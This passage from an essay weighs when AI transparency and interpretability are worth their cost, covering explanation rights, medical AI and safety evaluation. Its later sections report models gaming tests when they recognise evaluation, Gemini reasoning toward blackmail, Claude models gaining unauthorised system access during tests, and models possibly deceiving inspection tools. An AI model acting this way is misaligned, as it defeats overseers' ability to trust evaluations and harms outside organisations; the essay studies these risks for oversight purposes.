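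*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues that critics hold AI to a standard that people do not meet. A judge who refuses bail gives reasons without describing what happened in the judge's brain, and those reasons may not be the real cause of the decision. The paper quotes a researcher who says that a human credit checker is more likely to approve a well-dressed applicant than a dishevelled one. The checker would probably not mention clothes as a reason. Hinton makes a similar point in the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, noting that people recognise a written number without being able to explain how.

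Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation. They argue that the explanation should resemble the reasons people give one another, which refer to beliefs and aims, rather than describe a system's internal workings.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that AI is as transparent as people, but argues that its hidden processes are more dangerous. Human minds evolved slowly and resemble one another, so people know roughly what mistakes to expect. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different goals. Hill's extreme example is an AI that carries out an instruction by turning the universe into paper clips, which no human decision-maker would choose. KataGo is a milder example, since no human player of its strength would lose to the ring strategy.

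Hill's reply justifies more scrutiny of AI, but mainly because AI may be unreliable, so it would be much weaker for a system as robust as premise 3 requires. A difference in appeals would remain, though. Someone who loses before one judge can appeal to another who doesn't share the first judge's habits, but running the same model again on the same form normally gives the same score. Treating people and AI equally could also mean demanding more from people. An applicant has a legitimate complaint if a credit checker turns them down for looking dishevelled, even though such decisions are common.

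### Contesting a decision

Rudin describes how Glenn Rodriguez, a prisoner, was refused parole because of a miscalculated score from COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting arrests. According to the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, Rodriguez found the wrong entry on the form but could not show how much it mattered, because the company kept the weights secret. He would have had the same problem even if COMPAS's formula had been faultless. Someone could have solved it by correcting the entry and running the program again, without disclosing the weights.

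Challenging the formula itself is harder. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model and concluded that the scores depended on race even after allowing for age and previous offences. Rudin and colleagues objected that the scores do not change with age in a straight line. After removing the effect of age, they found that machine-learning methods predicted the rest of the score about as well without race as with it. Both sides had to infer the formula from its outputs. Anyone with the formula could have checked directly whether race was an input. However, a formula that ignores race can still affect racial groups differently through age and criminal record.

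European law now gives people some help with both kinds of challenge. In case C-203/22, an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the customer's credit score was good. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and an Austrian court asked what that means in practice.

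According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that assesses a customer's credit automatically must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that would not be a concise and intelligible explanation. If the company believes that the information includes trade secrets, it must give them to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

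Suppose a lender requires 600 points and an applicant has 585. A missed payment by someone else with the same name lowered the applicant's score by 40 points. The lender can say that the score would have been 625 without this entry, and the applicant would have got the loan. This is a *counterfactual*, a statement of what would have happened if some facts had been different. Testing a counterfactual takes a single run of the model, even for a neural network. Finding the smallest change that would alter the outcome can be much harder, as the complexity results for neural networks showed.

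An applicant can learn from a counterfactual which entry to dispute, but not whether lenders should deduct 40 points for a missed payment. To judge that rule, the applicant needs the lender's reasons for using it, and perhaps evidence about how often people with missed payments default.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies that use AI, notes that this right applies even when a person makes the final decision, whereas the GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply to those made solely by machine. Article 86 covers a list of high-risk systems, including many used for employment, education, credit and law enforcement, as the National Law Review notes. It probably wouldn't cover an AI surgeon, because the EU regulates medical devices under a separate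 list.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026, the amended Act's general application date, as Holistic AI's *Article 113* sets out. The GDPR right already applies, but Article 86 depends on the classification, so a company could argue that the Article 86 right has no practical effect until December 2027.

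### When the model does the wrong job well

A model can also do exactly what its developers specified and still do the wrong thing. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Because health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers estimated that correcting this would raise the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

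Improving the cost predictions would not have solved the problem. The researchers found the problem by comparing scores with medical records and checking what the program had been built to predict, without tracing its computation. Knowing the program's goal was more useful here than knowing how the model worked. For a language model, knowing the intended goal may not be enough, because training can produce behaviour that the developer never specified. That is one reason for the auditing games described earlier.

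The choice of goal also matters for responsibility. Some philosophers worry about a *responsibility gap*, in which nobody can be held responsible for a decision that nobody understands. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners whose workings they cannot fully explain. This seems right for the decision to use a system, and by the same reasoning developers are responsible for choosing its goal. Blame for a particular injury is different, because it may depend on whether the model, a sensor or the operator caused the injury.

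### Combining a model's answer with other knowledge

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes a "reconciliation problem", in which a doctor who disagrees with a black box has no rational way to resolve the disagreement. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, the system is right 90 percent of the time and the doctor 80 percent, and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 26 patients in every 100, and the system will be right about 18 of these and the doctor about 8. Without further information, the doctor should always defer to the system and will be right 90 percent of the time. A doctor who could always tell which of them was right would reach 98 percent. The actual gain would be smaller, because real errors overlap and nobody judges perfectly.

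These errors need not be faults in the model, since the doctor may know something that is not in its data. Rudin gives the example of 2HELPS2B, a score that hospitals use to predict seizures from brain recordings. It adds up points for six features, such as an earlier seizure, and its published risks closely follow

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − score)).

In 2HELPS2B, two points mean a seizure risk of about 27 percent and three points mean 50 percent. If the patient has just taken a drug that prevents seizures, the doctor can see that the score doesn't include the drug and lower the estimate. With a black box that uses the whole medical record, the doctor could not tell whether the estimate already reflected the drug. Rudin reports that 2HELPS2B is as accurate as black boxes and that its use cut monitoring time per patient by 63.6 percent.

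### Learning from a model

Holm also valued black boxes as guides to research. Neural networks can usually identify a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors had not known was possible. The outputs alone showed that men's and women's retinas differ, but to learn how, researchers have to study the network or examine retinas again, looking for the difference.

Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind went further in 2023 with the chess program AlphaZero. They looked for patterns in its internal activity that corresponded to ideas missing from human games, then chose positions that illustrated those ideas. Four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves in these positions and afterwards did better on new positions of the same kind. Four players are too few to show how well the method works, but the researchers could not have selected the positions this way from the program's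 moves alone. Mathematicians who simplify machine-written proofs are also trying to learn from AI, but they can work from the proof without examining the model.

People cannot always learn about the world from a readable model. London mentions one that associated a negative cocaine test with a higher chance of returning to hospital. This association might help a hospital predict who will return, but it does not show doctors what to change.

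### Explanations that do not serve their purpose

Even if people have good reasons to want an explanation, the available methods may not provide a useful one. In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current methods are unlikely to help doctors judge a prediction about an individual patient. A heat map can show which part of an X-ray influenced a network's prediction, but not which feature in that part did, and doctors may assume it was the one they would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues recommended thorough testing instead.

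Later evidence mostly supports them. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases and chest X-rays. The clinicians were right 73 percent of the time on their own. Predictions from a standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 with them. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 with them, a difference of about two points that could easily be due to chance.

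*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* replies that an explanation can be useful without reproducing a model's exact reasoning. That may be true for a doctor who wants a second opinion, and further experiments could show how much such explanations help. The argument is weaker when someone contests a decision, because the EU court requires a description of the procedure actually applied. Rudin objects that an explanation that is right 90 percent of the time is wrong 10 percent of the time, and a refused applicant's case may be in that 10 percent.

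Counterfactuals are safer in this respect because they describe what the model itself does with a different input. But there may be hundreds of true ones, and a lender could choose one that mentions the applicant's low income rather than their postcode. A regulator who can run the model could check for this.

### Which reasons require a view inside the model

| What a person wants to do | What is often enough | When someone has to look inside |
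|---|---|---|
| Choose by personal values | The results and side effects of each option | The model makes trade-offs that the developer has not disclosed |
| Contest a decision | The data used, the reasons for the rule, and counterfactuals | The parties dispute which procedure the model applied |
| Detect a wrong goal | The stated goal, and outcomes for different groups | Training may have produced a different goal |
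| Assign responsibility | Records, and a law on who pays | Blame depends on what caused the error |
| Combine the output with other knowledge | A list of the inputs, if it is short | The inputs are too many or too vague to show what the model has counted |
| Learn from the model | Its outputs, if they contain the new idea | The idea exists only in the model's internal activity |

Meeting most of these needs requires giving reasons for a decision, which a developer can often do without reducing the model's accuracy. When someone does have to inspect the model's inner workings, it doesn't have to be the person affected by the decision. A court's expert could examine a credit model on behalf of everyone it scores.

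The first section's formula leaves out all of these benefits. If *m* is the number of decisions that people want to contest, interpret or learn from, and *v* is the average benefit of transparency for each, then transparency is worthwhile when

*n* × *s* + *m* × *v* > *c*.

Making a system more robust reduces *n*, the number of faults, but not *m*. A lender with a faultless model still refuses some people, who may want to know why. Premise 2 is therefore reasonable for the address reader, whose decisions hardly anyone wants to contest, but not for systems that decide who gets credit or parole.

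## Whether transparency will matter in the long run

The argument ends with a forecast that transparency will matter less as AI systems become robust and self-contained. Whether this happens depends partly on how reliable future systems are and how well people can establish that from outside. It also depends on how much people can learn by looking inside a very large network, because an inspection that reveals nothing useful isn't worth doing, even when the need to understand the system is great.

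### Why the need might decline

Computer chips are the most encouraging precedent for trusting AI without fully understanding it. No single person understands all of the billions of transistors in a modern processor, but users trust it because processors have done arithmetic correctly for decades. If AI follows the same path, the demand for transparency will fade as systems build up a track record.

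However, a chip is less of a black box than this suggests. In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions slightly wrong. Intel estimated that this happened in about one in nine billion random divisions, so ordinary testing was unlikely to reveal it. The company's engineers traced the errors to five missing entries in a table that the chip used for division, and the episode cost Intel $475 million. The engineers could find the gap because someone had designed the table and knew what should be in it. Nobody understands a whole chip, but someone understands each part, whereas the parts of a large neural network have no designer to consult.

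A track record also has to carry over to the system's next job. A new processor does the same arithmetic as the old one, but people usually give a new AI model harder and more important work. Suppose that each year a developer halves the failure rate, but customers give the system so much more control that a failure would do three times the damage. The expected damage then grows by half each year and is more than seven times as large after five years. The good track record may itself cause this growth, because people delegate more to systems they trust.

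### Why the need might increase

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that understanding models becomes more urgent as they become more powerful. Training may produce a model that deceives people or seeks power, even if its developers didn't intend this. Testers can look for these faults by interacting with the model, but Amodei considers good behaviour unreliable evidence that a model isn't deceptive. He compares the method to asking people whether they are terrorists. Good behaviour in tests will be even weaker evidence if models get better at recognising when they are being tested.

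Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden harmful aim, and that models without one always pass a certain test. If a harmful model passes 20 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance that a model is harmful from 10 percent to about 2 percent. If harmful models can recognise the test and pass 90 percent of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to about 9 percent.

Amodei's long-term goal is an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably reveal many problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He expected interpretability to reach this point within 5 to 10 years, but feared that extremely capable systems would arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic had so far found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and Amodei thought that even a small model might have a billion or more. On that estimate, Anthropic had found at most about 3 percent of Sonnet's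 features.

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, had earlier suggested that models might become easier to inspect as they improve. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger's 2019 account of conversations with Olah, describes the expected pattern. Very simple models are easy to read, but somewhat larger networks are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need. More capable networks have clearer concepts. For example, Olah had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. He expected this trend to last until roughly human-level performance, when networks would start to use concepts that are still clear but foreign to people.

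In Hubinger's account, inspecting a model before release works only if the model is not trying to deceive the inspection tools. Amodei's argument holds only if inspection works even when the model is trying to deceive them, which requires a model's internal activity to be much harder to fake than its behaviour. This is plausible if developers train models only on their outputs, but less so if they also reward models for looking right under inspection. Olah saw benefits in such rewards, but he and several co-authors warned that the model might learn to fool the people inspecting it.

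### What recognising a test does to behaviour

Experiments can measure how much models already change their behaviour in tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With this line added, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7 percent of runs instead of 34 percent. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

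Testing only the announced version would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating rate by a factor of about five. This result is tentative because peralice did the work in a couple of days and compared the versions on only one task. But other evidence also suggested that obvious traps made the model look too good. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10 percent of runs on a benchmark of such traps, yet it also exploited the flaws in an ordinary programming problem that nobody had designed as a trap.

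Models can also behave worse in tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models responded to a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six behaved worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured shifted the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions shifting them in opposite directions.

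Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, an essay about how training teaches models to respond to judgement, describes a similar finding from Google DeepMind. Gemini took more unethical actions when it interpreted an artificial scenario as a puzzle, and in one case its reasoning gave blackmail as the solution. The essay contrasts this with a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, in which reasoning about being tested reduced a model's covert actions.

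These results support Amodei's view that behaviour in tests is unreliable evidence, but much of the unreliability seems to come from models misunderstanding what a test is for, not from deceit. Developers can correct some of it without looking inside the model, by making tests more realistic or by comparing test results with real use as Hsu and Arnesen did.

Anthropic also looks inside its models for signs that they recognize tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of an automated audit. A judge then scores the internal evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the evidence connects awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43 percent of transcripts reached this level, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models.

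This illustrates what inspection can add, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without knowing whether the awareness made the model look safer or more dangerous, a reader cannot use the 43 percent to correct the audit's results.

### Why METR considers the current risk low

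In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment (aims that conflict with their developers' aims) in most or all situations. One limitation it listed was that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's rating of this risk had risen from "very low" to "low".

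Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed these claims for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light, since they saw only the company's internal version of the document. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions.

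People's confidence in computer chips comes from a track record, which grows stronger with time, whereas confidence based on a model's limited capability disappears as models improve. By June, METR (2026) had run Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that they were not enough to put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

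METR published a further assessment in November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

Once developers can no longer treat a model's limited capability as a good reason for confidence, they will need evidence about what the model tends to do. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to game the benchmark. Low risk today is therefore no sign that transparency is becoming unnecessary, though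 this doesn't prove that inspecting a model's internals will provide better evidence.

### Inspection as one check among several

Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, once hoped that researchers would fully reverse-engineer AI models. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he said he no longer expected this and thought that no method of any kind would prove a model free of deception, because models are too complex and messy. Wiblin suggested that even if researchers understood 90 percent of what happened in a model, the deception could be in the other 10 percent.

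Nanda still expects partial understanding to be very useful. One of the simplest tools, the *linear probe*, is also one of the most successful. It multiplies the numbers in a model's internal activity by a set of weights and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights so that the total indicates one thing, such as whether a request is harmful. Probes have identified harmful requests with 99.9 percent accuracy, even when those requests had got past the model's usual refusals. They are cheap enough to run on every request, while using a second language model as a monitor might cost 100 times as much. But like the concept scores for image classifiers, they are little help in finding faults that nobody suspects.

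Nanda therefore recommends layering several imperfect safeguards. Developers already do this to some extent. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits by adversaries who try to make the model misbehave.

The layers provide more protection if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three checks each miss 20 percent of serious faults. If their failures are independent, only 0.8 percent of faults will get past all three. Now suppose one fault in ten gets past every check, perhaps because the model detects that each one is a test. Each check could still miss only 20 percent of faults, but together they would miss just over 10 percent. Inspection is most valuable as an extra layer when it catches faults that behavioural tests tend to miss, even if it catches fewer faults overall.

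### Whether detailed understanding is the wrong aim

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) criticise attempts to explain a model's behaviour through its individual neurons and circuits. They regard large networks as complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracking every molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph that a person could keep in mind takes up less than a kilobyte, under a billionth as much. A summary that short would have to leave out unusual cases, where the dangers often are.

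They also cite the field's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of neurons involved in one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The explanation worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly, so other parts of the model were probably involved too.

Hendrycks and Hiscott still recommend looking inside models, by studying patterns of activity across many neurons. Researchers can use these patterns to make a model more honest, for instance, without tracing how each neuron contributes. Nanda's probes also read such patterns, so the two positions are closer in practice than the essay's title suggests.

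The comparison of terabytes with kilobytes is a strong argument that no paragraph could completely explain a model. But people usually want to know something narrower, such as whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. That answer could be short even if a description of everything the model knows about medicine and French grammar would fill a library. Finding it may still take months, as it did with Chinchilla.

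Potts disputes the claim that interpretability has achieved little. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of analysing image networks to find a better classifier, and studies of how transformers represent word order helped developers build models that can handle very long texts. Potts concedes that the case is weaker for safety, because most gains there have come from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and robust software design.

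Potts also considers what to do if one's livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks. In the near term, Potts would rely on large teams of people and AI systems trying to expose the model's weaknesses from outside. But Potts would also invest seriously in interpretability, because Potts expects such tests to fail as the stakes rise and conditions become more hostile. On this reasoning, a method's value today is separate from the value of having it ready when people need it.

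### When transparency is worth its cost

A simple model shows how these disagreements fit together. It is only an illustration, and all the figures are invented. Let *p* be the chance that a system has a serious fault that testing has missed, *H* the harm the fault would do, and *d* the chance that inspection finds it in time. Leaving aside its other benefits, transparency is worth its cost *c* when

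*p* × *H* × *d* > *c*.

| | App that sorts holiday photographs | AI agent that helps run a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fault that testing missed (*p*) | 10% | 1% |
| Harm (*H*) | $50,000 | $10 billion |
| Chance that inspection finds it (*d*) | 30% | 10% |
| Expected benefit (*p* × *H* × *d*) | $1,500 | $10 million |
| Cost of inspection (*c*) | $20,000 | $2 million |

Inspection is worthwhile for the grid but not for the photographs, even though the grid agent is less likely to have a fault and inspection is less likely to find one if it exists.

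The same stakes may not justify building a transparent model from the start. Suppose training the grid agent costs $100 million, and a transparent architecture would need eight times as much computation, as one of the less demanding designs did. The extra cost would be $700 million. Even if transparency raised *d* from 10 to 60 percent, the expected benefit would be only $60 million. The possible harm would have to be about $117 billion for the benefit to match the extra cost.

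False alarms can also offset the benefit of inspection. If inspection wrongly flags 20 percent of sound systems, and each resulting delay costs $50 million, the expected cost is $9.9 million. That cancels almost all of the $10 million benefit for the grid. A developer therefore needs to know how often a tool raises false alarms as well as how often it finds real faults.

If the argument from track records is right, *p* will fall. If Amodei is right, *p* could stay high, because tests will miss more, and *H* will grow. Nanda expects a moderate *d*, while Hendrycks and Hiscott think *d* is close to zero for detailed inspection of large models. The model is inconclusive for catastrophes, because *p* is small and poorly known while *H* is enormous, so a slight change in the estimate of *p* can reverse the result. But under the model, greater reliability alone would not make transparency less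 important. If *p* falls to a tenth of its present value while people give AI systems ten times as much to control, the benefit of inspection stays the same.

### AI systems that explain other AI systems

Much of *c* comes from the time people spend, which AI could reduce. If a person needed ten minutes to label each of the 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, the job would take 5 million hours, or about 2,500 working years. Amodei describes how Anthropic used an AI system to identify what features meant.

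AI can also review many more written records than people could. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. To look for more cases, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. At five minutes per transcript, that review would have taken one person about 380 working years. Claude found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

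An earlier search relied on an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident. Anthropic found them only while assembling files to share with METR. Both searches dealt with text. Explaining a model's internal activity is harder because there is often no agreed answer to check an explanation against.

As Durán and Jongsma pointed out about medical AI, people also need a reason to trust the program that produces the explanation. Researchers can test an explanation by checking whether it predicts what the model will do in new cases, as they did with the bracket-counting circuit. They can also change the part of the model that the explanation identifies and see whether the behaviour changes as expected.

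Passing the second test may not be enough. Nanda describes how researchers altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When someone asked how to get to the tower, the model gave directions to Rome, so the researchers seemed to have found the stored fact and replaced it. But when someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model also answered "Rome". The change had left the original fact in place and added a signal strong enough to override other facts. People discovered this by testing a case in which replacing the fact and adding a signal would lead to different answers. An AI explainer would be more trustworthy if a second system, preferably from another developer, searched for such cases.

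Keeping the explainer's reports out of the other model's training would also help, for the reason Olah and his co-authors gave. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so outside scientists can form their own views. Without that evidence, readers would have to trust both the explainer and the company that ran it.

These measures work better when an explainer reports a fault in a model than when it reports none. If it reports that a model cheats whenever a certain word appears, anyone can check by typing the word. A report of no faults can't be checked so directly, so its value depends on how often the explainer finds faults that exist. Developers can estimate this by planting faults in some models, leaving others sound, and counting the explainer's misses and false alarms. If it found all 50 of 50 planted faults, they could be 95 percent confident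 that it finds at least 94 percent of faults of that kind, though, as with the auditing games, the result might not carry over to natural faults.
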